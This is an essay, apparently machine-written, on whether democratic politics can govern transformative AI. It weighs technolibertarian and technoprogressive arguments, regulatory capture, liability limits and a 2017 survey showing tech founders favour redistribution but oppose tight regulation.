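# Whether democratic politics can govern transformative AI, given the political power of technology firms

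## What would it mean for politics to govern transformative AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise requires human thought, such as writing, programming or scientific research. A few companies, most of them American, train the most capable AI models and are known as frontier developers. Governments already regulate aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants. People disagree about whether democracies can do the same for advanced AI, partly because the technology changes quickly and partly because its developers are rich and politically active. Some writers argue that only a more active politics than today's, with new coalitions and institutions, could govern it.

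### Transformative AI

The term comes from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used it for AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a great deal to judgment, Karnofsky added a more concrete version, under which any one of three kinds of AI would qualify:

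- AI able to do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a change
- AI able to do, at roughly the cost of human workers, the jobs that in 2016 made up most full-time employment or more than half of all wages in the world
- an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main cause of the change

The definition depends on a system's effects, so a system can meet it without being conscious or matching people at everything. This makes it broader than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to perform any intellectual task a human can, and broader than superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an intellect that far exceeds humans in almost every field. It also covers cases where the dangerous user is a government.

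Many people use the word "transformative" more loosely. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) cites consultants who spoke of AI transforming business and others who compared it to electricity, and judges that the effects then in view fall far short of Karnofsky's threshold. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, concedes that most newcomers misunderstand the definition. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) sets a higher bar, requiring that unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than humans, and adds that no such transformation has happened yet. The broad sense, AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution, is the useful one for questions of government. But nobody can be certain that a technology meets this definition until its effects have arrived,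 so a law has to rely on some sign that officials can check beforehand, such as a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities.

### What governing it involves

Governing transformative AI means making binding rules, finding out whether firms obey them, and being able to stop a project that is too dangerous to continue. A government can have one of these powers without the others.

A rule is binding when a firm must follow it or face a fine or worse, even if the firm disagrees with it. Voluntary promises don't bind firms in this way. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies agreed with the White House in early December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. The news site Semafor called the accord that set this deadline "nonbinding" (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety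 Control Deadlines*, 2026), so a company can miss the deadline without breaking the law.

Checking compliance requires people who understand the models and have a legal right to inspect them. Political scientists call a government's ability to carry out its decisions "state capacity", which includes staff, expertise, money and legal powers. Where this capacity is limited, the checking falls to auditors hired by the firms, who have a reason to be lenient if they want to be hired again.

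*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft from Senate negotiators that would let the federal government block unsafe models and place AI firms under a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm. The futurist David Wood, who directs Transpolitica, compares the power to halt an AI project to the cord that Toyota assembly workers could pull to stop the line if they noticed a serious fault. Stopping the line reduced output at first but later improved both quality and output. Wood acknowledges in *Evolution and enforcement*, a chapter of his book *The Singularity Principles* (2022), that a company that halts alone may fall behind its rivals, so he wants legal penalties to enforce the halt.

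### How firms exert influence, and who is involved

Lobbying is direct contact with lawmakers and officials to influence their decisions. Companies lobby through their own staff and outside firms, offering draft wording, arguments and technical advice. US federal law requires them to register and report what they spend.

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them. In practice, it runs its own advertisements for or against candidates. Political money from AI companies supports differing aims. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, part of a political fundraising operation for AI safety.

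Federal preemption occurs when a national law or rule overrides US state laws. Congress can use it to replace state laws with a stricter or looser federal standard, or to remove them and put little in their place. A House draft from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would override state AI laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Senate draft that includes a power to block models would also override state laws. Support for a federal AI law is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that someone wants more regulation or less.

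Regulatory capture occurs when a rule or agency serves the industry it regulates instead of the public. This can happen when an agency depends on the industry for information and recruits, or when a rule costs so much to follow that only the largest firms can afford it. People who agree on little else fear capture. *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington* (Mehlman and Perault, 2024) points to a UK parliamentary report that cited warnings from both Andreessen Horowitz and the Open Markets Institute. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that funds AI startups and employs Perault as its head of AI policy, warned of a cartel protected by government. The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, worried that dominant companies would turn their economic weight into influence over regulators.

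As of December 2026, the companies at the centre of American policy are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and the chip designer Nvidia. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists these six as meeting the White House's AI task force, which adopted its charter in October (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Members of Congress have introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), and Democrats will hold both chambers from January (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). State legislatures pass their own AI laws, and the European Union has its AI Act. Outside government, Andreessen Horowitz warns against heavy regulation, Public First Action raises money for the safety cause, and the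 AI Now Institute, a research group, criticises the industry's power.

### Four positions on technology and politics

In *Four political futures* (2015), Wood predicted that arguments about fast-changing technology would displace the contest between left and right within ten to twenty years. He sorted the likely answers into four positions. He advocates the fourth, but the classification is useful even to readers who disagree with him.

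Technosceptics expect technology to change society less than enthusiasts claim. They point out that railways and electrification also caused rapid change, and that the washing machine may have improved lives as much as the smartphone. Wood replies that technology adds to human knowledge, which in turn yields more technology. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* reports mixed evidence on AI: models quickly reach the ceiling of every existing benchmark, but the economic effects have so far been disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing.

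Technoconservatives agree that the changes will be very large, and want to slow or stop them for that reason. Wood objected in 2015 that a halt would give up cures for terrible diseases along with the dangers, and that it would need every country to abstain and to trust that all the others were abstaining. He has since moved a long way towards the technoconservatives on AI. In *The biggest blockages to successful governance of advanced AI*, an August 2025 post on his blog, dw2, he puts first a global pause on new kinds of AI that could lead to self-improving AGI. He puts the chance of such a pause at about two in three; one of his readers put it at one in a hundred. The pause would cover one kind of technology and end once people could be confident of safety, so it fits within his own camp, and it shows that someone can want to stop a particular project without being an opponent of technology.

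Technolibertarians want technology to develop faster. They hold that technology and free markets, with minimal government, will solve social problems, including those that technology causes. For instance, engineered organisms might draw carbon from the air, and desalination might end water shortages. Critics use the word "solutionism" for the habit of treating social and political problems as technical ones that a product can fix. But technolibertarians also make a serious argument against government. They argue that politicians seek to expand their own power and understand new technology badly, that their regulations address yesterday's problems, and that established companies capture the regulators. Wood saw considerable support for the position in parts of Silicon Valley, but that does not establish how many founders hold it.

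Technoprogressives share the enthusiasm but think technology can greatly improve life only with democratic control and good regulation. Wood's argument for this is mostly that markets fail, sometimes disastrously, when costs such as pollution fall on outsiders or when a few firms gain a monopoly. He also accepts most of the criticism of government. He writes that both camps know political intervention is often clumsy and self-serving, but that they disagree about "whether it's worth seeking better politics and better legislation".

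So much depends on whether bad government can be repaired. The libertarian Patri Friedman was pessimistic. In Cato Unbound's *Beyond Folk Activism* (2009), he called political advocacy "an utter waste of time", even for libertarian ends. He wrote that decades of argument and research had brought a libertarian state no closer, because bad policies arise from the way people interact and nobody designs them. Wood's reply, in Transpolitica's *Uplifting politics*, is to recruit more capable regulators with both technical and legal skills. But he admits that such people will not work for an incompetent government, so politics has to improve first, which the pessimists doubt it can.

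Mehlman and Perault made a similar distinction in 2024 without using Wood's terms. They divided Washington into "AI regulation optimists", who think government can devise workable rules, and "AI regulation skeptics", who expect rules to stifle innovation and protect large companies from competition. Many of the optimists were also bullish about the technology. A futurist who favours regulation and an employee of a firm wary of it thus describe much the same split, which is some evidence that it is real.

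### The argument in premises

From the technoprogressive side comes an argument that politics must become stronger before it can govern AI. Wood comes close to stating it in full in *Evolution and enforcement*. Companies racing to build powerful technology have huge financial motives to evade the law, he writes, and enough money to buy the support of "tame politicians". Only an equally strong counterforce can check them, and that counterforce is democratic politics. In numbered form the argument runs:

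1. Transformative AI needs public rules.
2. The firms that build it, and their leaders, resist such rules.
3. They have the power to succeed.
4. Ordinary politics is too weak to overcome their resistance.
5. Therefore, good government of transformative AI requires a more vigorous politics.

"More vigorous" here means organised public pressure, new coalitions and new institutions strong enough to make binding rules for AI firms.

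Technolibertarians reject premise 1, but there are distributional as well as safety reasons to accept it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* warns that, without redistribution, a narrow group such as the owners of AI labs and data centres would probably capture the gains from faster growth.

Premise 2 is false if it means that firms oppose every rule. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brad Smith of Microsoft both suggested a new federal agency for AI. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* treats such statements as fickle, saying that companies presented themselves as "pro-regulation" in 2023 and changed their position when power in Washington shifted. The argument still works with the weaker premise that firms resist the rules that would constrain them most.

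Premises 3 and 4 describe the same balance of power from opposite sides, so evidence for one is largely evidence for the other and should not be counted twice. Part of the firms' power is structural, meaning they have influence even without lobbying because governments depend on their investment, services or technology. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) warns that as AI spreads through finance, health care and public administration, the companies that control the underlying models take on roles that once belonged to public institutions. Salience, the attention voters pay to an issue, can counter the firms' power because politicians have more reason to defy a powerful industry when more voters are watching.

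The legal scholar Cohen (2025) goes further, arguing that the power of technology oligarchs is, by design, largely immune to the traditional tools of economic regulation. This supports premise 4 but complicates the conclusion. If the tools do not work, more public pressure to use them will not help, and a vigorous politics would have to invent others.

### Necessary and sufficient

The conclusion is that transformative AI will not be governed well without a more vigorous politics. A single workable alternative would refute this. For example, an ordinary legislature might pass an adequate law after a frightening accident, or firms might accept binding rules because each wants its rivals held to them. The conclusion also does not follow from the fact that some kind of politics is unavoidable. Wood wrote in Transpolitica's *Transcending Politics* (2018) that the way to a healthier society "inevitably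 involves politics", but a defender of Congress as it stands could agree with that.

A vigorous politics is sufficient only if it could govern transformative AI by itself. A politics strong enough to make binding rules can by definition make them, but those rules might still be unwise, unenforceable, too late, or without effect in other countries. dw2's *Design commitments for trustworthy technoprogressive governance* (2026) separates the task of designing institutions that deserve trust from that of giving them enough leverage that the most powerful actors cannot simply opt out. Public pressure mainly affects leverage. A movement could win that leverage and still create a bad regulator, and companies might ignore a well-designed regulator that has no movement behind it.

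In *The Oligarch Control Problem*, a December 2025 post, Wood argues that the public loses its leverage over the owners of near-AGI systems once those systems can do almost all jobs better than people. If he is right, vigorous democratic politics could be necessary and still fail because it acts too late. He also argues that, to succeed, democratic politics must watch politicians as closely as it watches corporations, and needs enough international agreement that firms elsewhere face comparable rules.

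## Does technology solve social problems better than government does?

Technolibertarians reject the first premise, that transformative AI needs public rules, because they think inventors and markets deal with social problems better than officials do. The belief is older than today's AI industry, and its best-known advocates have defended quite different versions of it.

### From Barlow to Andreessen

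On 8 February 1996 President Clinton signed a telecommunications law that threatened fines of up to $250,000 for indecency online. The same day John Perry Barlow, co-founder of the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, told the world's governments in *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (Barlow, 1996) that they had no authority over the internet. He wrote that internet users would identify any wrongs among themselves and address them "by our means", with the Golden Rule as the only law that everyone would recognise. He did not explain what would happen to people who broke it. The US Supreme Court struck down the new law's indecency provisions in 1997, after civil liberties groups sued, so a branch of government secured the freedom Barlow wanted, rather than users acting by their own means.

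By 2009 the hope had become one of escaping politics. Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and invested early in Facebook, wrote in Cato Unbound's *The Education of a Libertarian* (2009) that he no longer believed "that freedom and democracy are compatible". He argued that capitalism was unpopular with voters and that the government's response to the financial crisis had ended any hope of persuading them. He concluded that libertarians should look for places beyond the reach of politics, such as the internet, outer space and seasteads (settlements on the open ocean). But he conceded that an escape into the internet might be "more imaginary than real", and he warned against the utopian idea that technology guarantees freedom by itself. He thought politics and technology were in a race that either might win. His argument is about liberty and gives no reason to expect technology to reduce poverty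 or prevent epidemics better than government does.

The American Prospect's *Silicon Valley Needs Washington After All* (2026) reports that seasteading and similar attempts to escape government either never started or collapsed. Thiel himself returned to politics. Slobodian's *How Tech Libertarians Fell in Love with US Government* (2024) notes that Thiel spoke at the 2016 Republican convention and that Palantir, the data-analysis firm he co-founded, gets nearly half its revenue from public money.

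Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and later Andreessen Horowitz, made the broadest claim. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he wrote that more technology can solve any material problem, whether nature or technology caused it. As evidence he cited past successes, including the Green Revolution against starvation, electric light against darkness and vaccines against pandemics. He called AI a "universal problem solver" and concluded that slowing it will lead to deaths it could have prevented, which he called "a form of murder". His list of enemies includes the precautionary principle, tech ethics and risk management, but also monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture.

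The successes are weaker evidence than they look. The Green Revolution, which raised harvests in poor countries with new varieties of wheat and rice, relied on charitable foundations and on governments that subsidised fertiliser and bought the grain. Governments also fund much vaccine research, buy the doses and run the campaigns. Even the nuclear programme whose loss Andreessen regrets was a government plan, President Nixon's Project Independence. Passing laws could not have produced better wheat, but the inventions ended hunger and disease only where someone, often the state, also paid for and distributed them.

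Andreessen is more moderate than some of his critics allow. He denies being a utopian, as Faster, Please!'s *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics* points out in his defence. He also writes that markets create the wealth that pays for basic research, welfare and national defence, so he still wants a government. His practical complaint is narrower. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups. These texts don't establish how many founders agree with them, and American Affairs' *Rewriting the Californian Ideology* (2025) argues that Silicon Valley was never purely libertarian.

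### The Californian Ideology and solutionism

Two British critics, Barbrook and Cameron (1995), had objected to such ideas in *The Californian Ideology* before Barlow wrote his declaration. They traced the ideas to an unlikely merger between the hippies of San Francisco, who had hoped that electronic media would give everyone a voice, and the New Right of the Reagan years, who wanted free markets. Technological determinism, the belief that technology pushes society in a direction politics cannot change, let people expect both an "electronic agora", where citizens debate as equals, and an electronic marketplace, where some grow rich, without having to choose between them. Barbrook and Cameron thought this left well-paid technical workers blind to the racism, poverty and pollution around them. According to Tech Policy Press' *Thirty Years On, the Californian Ideology Is Alive and Well*, Californian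 readers were most annoyed by the reminder that Thomas Jefferson, whose democracy the enthusiasts hoped to revive online, owned slaves.

All this helps explain why the belief was attractive, but its convenience doesn't make it false. In *No Exit Opportunities*, published in American Affairs, the political scientist Henry Farrell accuses Silicon Valley investors of mistaking their business models for a political philosophy. But he also finds real idealism among them, and thinks it makes the mistake harder for them to see.

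Evgeny Morozov attacked the reasoning behind technical fixes, which he called solutionism, in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), part of which Policy Options reprinted. He argues that solutionists assume they know what the problem is before investigating it, and that they want to remove some things that are useful, such as inefficiency and ambiguity in politics. For instance, when a legislature takes months to pass a bill, the delay gives opponents time to find its faults. His objection therefore differs from the older complaint that technical fixes don't work, because a fix that works as intended can still leave people worse off.

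Morozov's main example is the online university course. The start-up Coursera graded a student's work by averaging the marks given by five randomly chosen classmates. This is cheap and may be good enough for passing on facts, but it is a poor substitute when the aim is to teach critical thinking. Morozov cites research at Williams College which found that personal contact with professors was the best predictor of students' intellectual success. He also fears that administrators who are short of money will choose the cheap version and lose interest in more demanding reforms. Support for such courses is not limited to libertarians. Wood, who is not one, recommended them in 2015 as a way to cut the cost of university.

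LSE's *Book Review* (2013) called the book "scathing, inspiring and inconsistent", and a hostile review, *Net Skeptic's Conservative*, complained that Morozov had mistaken a handful of internet evangelists for a general trend. That is a fair criticism of his picture of Silicon Valley, but it doesn't answer his point about who defines the problem. If AI replaces millions of workers, an engineer may see a shortage of income that cheaper goods will fix, while the workers may care more about their lost bargaining power, and no product can settle which view is right.

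### What officials know and what they want

Economists have made a better case against government than the manifestos do, and part of that case concerns knowledge. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek 1945, on Econlib) asks how a society can use its resources well when no single person knows all the relevant facts. Much of what people need to know is about particular circumstances of time and place, such as which machine stands idle this week, rather than science, and almost everyone knows some things of this kind that nobody else does. Prices let people act on this knowledge without anyone collecting it first. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers who use tin look for substitutes without having to find out why. A planning office would have to gather all their knowledge before it could do as well. Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2021) extends the argument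 to tariffs, subsidies and industrial policy, whose advocates must also explain where officials would get the knowledge.

This is a strong argument against planning an economy but a much weaker one against regulating it. An official can forbid a factory to poison a river without knowing what every household wants to buy. Hayek accepted rules of that kind, and in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he acknowledged that prices leave out some harms, such as factory smoke. The price of an AI model also leaves out the risk to bystanders, because it reflects only what the buyer and seller stand to gain or lose. Regulators do know too little about AI, but for a different reason from Hayek's planners, who needed knowledge scattered among millions of people. A few companies hold nearly all the information about what new models did in safety tests, and a law can make them hand it over.

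Hayek's argument also counts against founders who think they know how to fix other people's lives. Morozov says some would count Hayek among the critics of solutionism. In Programmable Mutter's *What went wrong with the Silicon Valley right*, Farrell describes the industry's cult of progress as an inverted version of Hayek's "religion of the engineers" that worships markets and AI instead of the state.

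Public choice theory, which James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock helped to found in the 1960s, assumes that politicians and officials pursue their own interests much as everyone else does. Politicians want votes, and officials want bigger budgets and no scandals. A rule that brings each firm in a small industry a million dollars and costs each consumer one dollar will have determined defenders and hardly any opponents. Taxi rules are a familiar example. Farrell recounts that Uber began in the belief that cities had shaped their transport rules to favour existing operators, and persistently broke those rules, expecting them to change. Technolibertarians also complain, in Wood's account, that politicians cannot pick winners and keep funding wasteful projects because spending is hard to stop once it has started.

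But businesspeople pursue their own interests too. A firm with enough political power to capture a regulator will still have that power if the regulator disappears. Farrell points out that Silicon Valley combines its love of markets with a fondness for monopoly. Thiel, for example, taught students that competition was for losers. Farrell concludes that free markets need a state that is both powerful and constrained. He illustrates this with Silk Road, an online drug market whose founder, Ross Ulbricht, expected competition to keep order without any government. When a vendor threatened to publish the names of other vendors and customers, Ulbricht tried to have him killed. Probably nobody died, and one of the supposed hit men was an undercover agent. An illegal market is a harsh test, because its founder could hardly call the police, but legal businesses rely on being able to call them more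 than their owners tend to notice. Public choice theory gives good reasons to design a government carefully and to worry about how it might abuse its power, but it does not show that firms behave better when nobody supervises them.

### Old rules and missing inventions

Rules also stay in force after the reasons for them are gone. Repealing a law takes time and votes, and the people who have adapted to it will lobby to keep it. An industry barred from building also cannot learn to build more cheaply. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) cites the writer J. Storrs Hall, who argued that regulation "clobbered the learning curve" for nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation in the United States.

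Nuclear power is a mixed example. Strict licensing raised American costs, but high interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand also led utilities to cancel reactors in the 1970s and 1980s. In France, a state-owned utility carried out a government plan and was supplying most of the country's electricity from reactors within about fifteen years. This history counts against particular American rules more than against government in general. Expiry dates are the usual remedy for outdated rules, but a decision to leave an industry unregulated can also become outdated.

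For AI, the most important part of the libertarian case is the harm caused by delay. Adam Thierer, who wrote on technology policy at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, argues for "permissionless innovation", a default under which entrepreneurs may develop new technologies without first asking an official. The opposite default is the precautionary principle, which holds back an invention until its developers show it is safe. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer argues that policy based on fear of hypothetical worst cases leaves people with less innovation, fewer chances to learn and fewer economic opportunities.

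Officials can easily overlook the harm caused by delay. Newspapers report the injuries when a regulator approves a dangerous drug, but some patients die because a good drug was delayed, and nobody knows it would have saved them. Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* describes dying cancer patients who had to wait for permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to try new drugs, and quotes Thierer's remark that strict precaution would have banned planes, trains and cars.

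Thierer is right that these losses are real, but the disasters that regulators prevent are just as hard to see. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. If it had been harmless, her refusal would have looked like a pointless delay.

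Thierer's example of aircraft depends on trial and error. Early aeroplanes crashed, each crash killed a few people, and engineers learned from the wreckage. This method works if the survivors of a mistake can try again. Supporters of permissionless innovation allow for this to some extent. The Manhattan Institute presents innovators as "innocent until proven guilty", but makes an exception when there is a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. Much of the dispute over AI is about what counts as a compelling case. A technoprogressive might be convinced by a test in which a model helped to design a weapon, while a technolibertarian might not be convinced until someone had used such a weapon.

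Neither side wants to abolish the state. Thierer lists courts, property rights and contracts among the institutions that policymakers should promote. Some of his critics, in Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, call the choice between innovation and regulation a false one. They dismiss the conflict too easily, since a licence that takes a year to obtain delays innovation by a year.

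### Who paid for computers and the internet?

In its early decades, the internet was close to a public project, although Barlow told governments that they could not build cyberspace "as though it were a public construction project". Barbrook and Cameron had already pointed out that IBM built its first programmable digital computer after a request from the US Defense Department during the Korean War, and that for about twenty years the internet depended almost completely on federal money, channelled through the armed forces and universities. The American Prospect adds that the Apollo space programme bought the chips that made Silicon Valley possible, and that the Reagan administration helped the chipmaker Intel when Japanese competition threatened it. The journalist Paulina Borsook, quoted in Amor Mundi's *Using Technology to Deepen Democracy* (2005), listed less obvious subsidies, such as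 public universities and mortgage guarantees for the industry's workers.

Government funding does not prove that the money was well spent, though. Barbrook and Cameron also mention the British government's grant of £17,470 towards the Difference Engine, a mechanical calculator that its inventor, Charles Babbage, never finished. A technolibertarian could reasonably count that grant as wasted public money. Barbrook and Cameron credit amateurs with inventing the personal computer, and they describe the history of computing as that of a mixed economy in which private enterprise played an important part. Their stronger claim, that computers and the internet could have appeared only with massive state subsidies, is impossible to check because nobody can observe how computing would have developed without the Cold War.

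The history refutes the claim that governments can never pick winners. It barely weakens Thierer's argument, because funding research is different from requiring permission to use the results. A libertarian could say that the internet did well because the government funded the research and mostly left the engineers alone. But the industry did grow with the state's help, and some investors now want the state involved. In *Silicon Valley and Washington Must Build Together*, Stephens (2026) calls for the two to govern jointly.

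### A firm that cannot pay for the harm it causes

A technolibertarian can admit that AI might do great damage and still prefer lawsuits to regulators. On this view, firms should be free to build what they like but have to pay for any harm, because a firm that expects to pay will take care without an official telling it how. But Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a firm cannot pay out more than it owns, so it has too little reason to avoid a harm larger than its assets.

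Suppose a firm has $1 trillion in assets and a project that will earn it $50 billion but carries a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion. But after a disaster the victims could collect only the firm's $1 trillion, so its expected liability is $10 billion. The firm expects to gain $40 billion overall, so it proceeds. If it could pay for all the harm, it would expect to lose $50 billion and would stop.

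A good reply is that the $50 billion is only the firm's profit, and the project may be worth far more to everyone else. Andreessen cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators capture only about 2% of the value they create. If that held here, the project would be worth $2.5 trillion in total, and a firm that faced full liability would abandon a project that society ought to want.

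| Whose point of view | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm, liable only up to its assets | $50 billion | $10 billion | $40 billion gain |
| The firm, if it could pay in full | $50 billion | $100 billion | $50 billion loss |
| Society, if the firm captures all the value | $50 billion | $100 billion | $50 billion loss |
| Society, if the firm captures 2% of the value | $2.5 trillion | $100 billion | $2.4 trillion gain |

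On these numbers, the project benefits society as long as the firm captures less than half of its value. But Nordhaus's 2% is an average across the American economy and may not fit a particular AI project. Society also might not lose the whole $2.5 trillion if the firm stopped. If a rival would build the same thing more safely a year later, society would lose only one year of the benefits.

The reply also leaves out precautions. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 billion and halves the chance of disaster to 0.5%. It would save society $50 billion in expected harm but save the firm only $5 billion in expected liability, so the firm would not buy it. This holds whether the project is worth $50 billion or $2.5 trillion, because the safeguard does not change the benefits. So Nordhaus's estimate may justify the project, but it cannot justify omitting the safeguard. A law could require the safeguard,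 and the firm would still expect to make $25 billion and go ahead.

The gap between the firm's interest and the public's also widens as the possible harm grows. This firm will accept up to a 5% chance of disaster, because a 5% chance of losing its $1 trillion offsets the $50 billion it hopes to earn. If the project is worth $2.5 trillion to society, society could accept up to a 25% chance of a $10 trillion loss, so the firm is more cautious than society needs it to be. For a $50 trillion loss, society's limit falls to 5%, the same as the firm's. For any larger loss, the firm takes too much risk, even though it captures only 2% of the project's value.

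These figures are invented, and nobody knows how likely AI is to cause a disaster. A regulator would not necessarily choose better than the firm, either. An official who blocks a useful project does not bear the loss of its benefits, and so has a judgment-proof problem too.

The arithmetic also treats harm as a sum of money that victims can collect, but human extinction would leave no victims to compensate, and a dictatorship that nobody could remove might leave no court to sue in. Larger reserves or compulsory insurance would narrow the gap in the example but wouldn't help in those cases. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a choice is irreversible and better information is on its way, waiting has a value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. This doesn't justify waiting forever, since the patients who die during a delay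 are also lost for good. But a society can't learn by trial and error from a mistake it doesn't survive, and it can usually still carry out a postponed project later.

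## Are technology founders libertarians, and do AI firms oppose regulation?

A 2017 survey is the best evidence on how far other founders share the views of Thiel and Andreessen. Most of the founders who answered it were Democrats who wanted higher taxes on the rich and less regulation of business. Some of the richest founders have since moved to the Republicans. Several AI companies have asked for regulation, but critics doubt their stated reasons.

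### The 2017 survey

Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, compared technology entrepreneurs with other Americans. They sampled at random from the people listed as founders or chief executives in 2013 on Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. In late February 2017 they contacted 4,245 of these people, and 691 (16%) replied. They excluded 88 who were neither US citizens nor residents, leaving 603 to analyse. The most common kind of respondent was a millionaire running a company of about 100 employees. For comparison, they surveyed 1,152 donors to the two parties and 1,636 members of the public, and a year later they added Stanford University students.

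The entrepreneurs leaned heavily towards the Democrats. In 2016, 75% had supported Hillary Clinton and 9% Donald Trump. They also favoured redistribution. 83% supported higher taxes on people earning over $1 million a year, and 82% supported universal health care even if it meant higher taxes. On trade, 87% thought free-trade agreements were good, and 44% would put the well-being of people abroad ahead of that of Americans.

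Their views on regulation were very different. Some 82% thought it was too hard to fire workers, 74% wanted labour unions to lose influence, and 70% opposed regulating Uber as strictly as taxis. On a scale that combined several such questions, they were more hostile to regulation than ordinary Republicans and about as hostile as Republican donors. Broockman and colleagues also asked everyone to choose among four combinations of views:

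| View | Technology entrepreneurs | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Democrats (public) | Republicans (public) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate business tightly and redistribute | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% | 53.8% | 28.8% |
| Redistribute, but don't regulate tightly | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% | 36.3% | 34.5% |
| Regulate tightly, but don't redistribute | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 6.0% | 9.3% |
| Do neither | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% | 3.9% | 27.4% |

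Stanford computer science students were the only other group in which a majority favored redistribution without tight regulation. In an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business, the researchers described this position as letting markets operate and redistributing income afterwards, and said some people call it "liberaltarian".

*Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*, published on Crooked Timber, says that over 75% of founders "explicitly rejected libertarian ideology". The figure comes from a single question about whether people would like to live in a society whose government provided defence and police and otherwise left everyone alone to earn what they could. Only 23.5% of the entrepreneurs agreed, compared with 43.8% of Democrats in the general public. Few of those Democrats can have wanted to abolish public pensions and Medicare, so some respondents may simply have liked the sound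 of being left alone.

The question also describes a far smaller state than most technolibertarians want. A founder can reject such a small state and still think that governments should leave AI alone. In the four-way question, 79% of the entrepreneurs chose one of the two answers that opposed tight regulation. So most founders rejected libertarianism as a whole but shared its opposition to tight regulation, which is the part that matters most for AI law. They might have accepted a tax on AI profits while opposing a requirement to have a licence to build AI.

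### Values or self-interest?

Founders make more money when regulation is light, so their dislike of it could be self-interest. To test this, Broockman and colleagues asked half of the entrepreneurs whether it was fair for Uber to raise its fares when demand was high, and 93% said yes. They asked the other half about florists who raise their prices on holidays, and 96% called that fair, although florists have nothing to do with their industry. Among the public, only 43% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans thought Uber's pricing was fair, and about six in ten in each party thought the florists' pricing was unfair.

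In a further experiment, people rated from 1 to 4 how far they agreed that government regulation of business does more harm than good. For some of them, the question named a particular industry instead of business in general. Entrepreneurs agreed 0.28 points more strongly when it named technology and 0.50 points less strongly when it named finance, a gap of 0.78 points. The gap was the same among Democratic donors, who had no special stake in the technology industry, so self-interest may not explain the entrepreneurs' answers.

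The results for students support the same conclusion. Among computer science majors, 57% wanted redistribution without tight regulation, compared with 39% of biology majors at the same university. The computer science majors had no companies to protect yet, although some may have been thinking about the companies they hoped to found.

All this is good evidence that founders' values matter as well as their interests. It doesn't show what they do when the two conflict, since they have no stake in how florists behave. It also isn't especially reassuring for supporters of regulation, because a subsidy might persuade a founder who objects only to a rule's cost, but might not persuade one who objects on principle.

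The survey is also almost ten years old, and it missed the people who matter most for AI, because OpenAI (founded in 2015) and Anthropic (2021) were not on the 2013 list. Founders whose companies had closed were less likely to be reached. Every answer counted equally, but political influence is very unequal. A handful of billionaires could disagree with the other 600 founders and have more effect on policy than all of them.

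### The turn towards the Republicans

Newer evidence comes mainly from votes and donations. According to Newser's *A Look at How Billionaires Are Quietly Swaying Elections*, more than 80% of federal campaign donations by the 100 richest Americans went to Republicans in 2024. That figure covers every industry, but some of the best-known technology investors moved in the same direction. Fortune (2024) put Andreessen and Ben Horowitz at the head of the venture capitalists spending heavily on politics, with a conservative lean.

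Tech workers and Silicon Valley voters mostly did not follow the founders who moved towards Trump. Benton Institute's *Silicon Valley workers learn to worry about their politics* reports that workers at Meta, Alphabet and Apple overwhelmingly backed Democratic candidates in 2024, and almost seven in ten Silicon Valley voters opposed Trump, according to Fortune (2025). The shift was partial even among the rich. Eight of the top twenty contributors to Joe Biden's 2024 campaign came from Silicon Valley, according to the New York Review of Books, and Noahpinion's *Understanding the new Tech Right* argued in summer 2024 that the list of prominent converts was still short.

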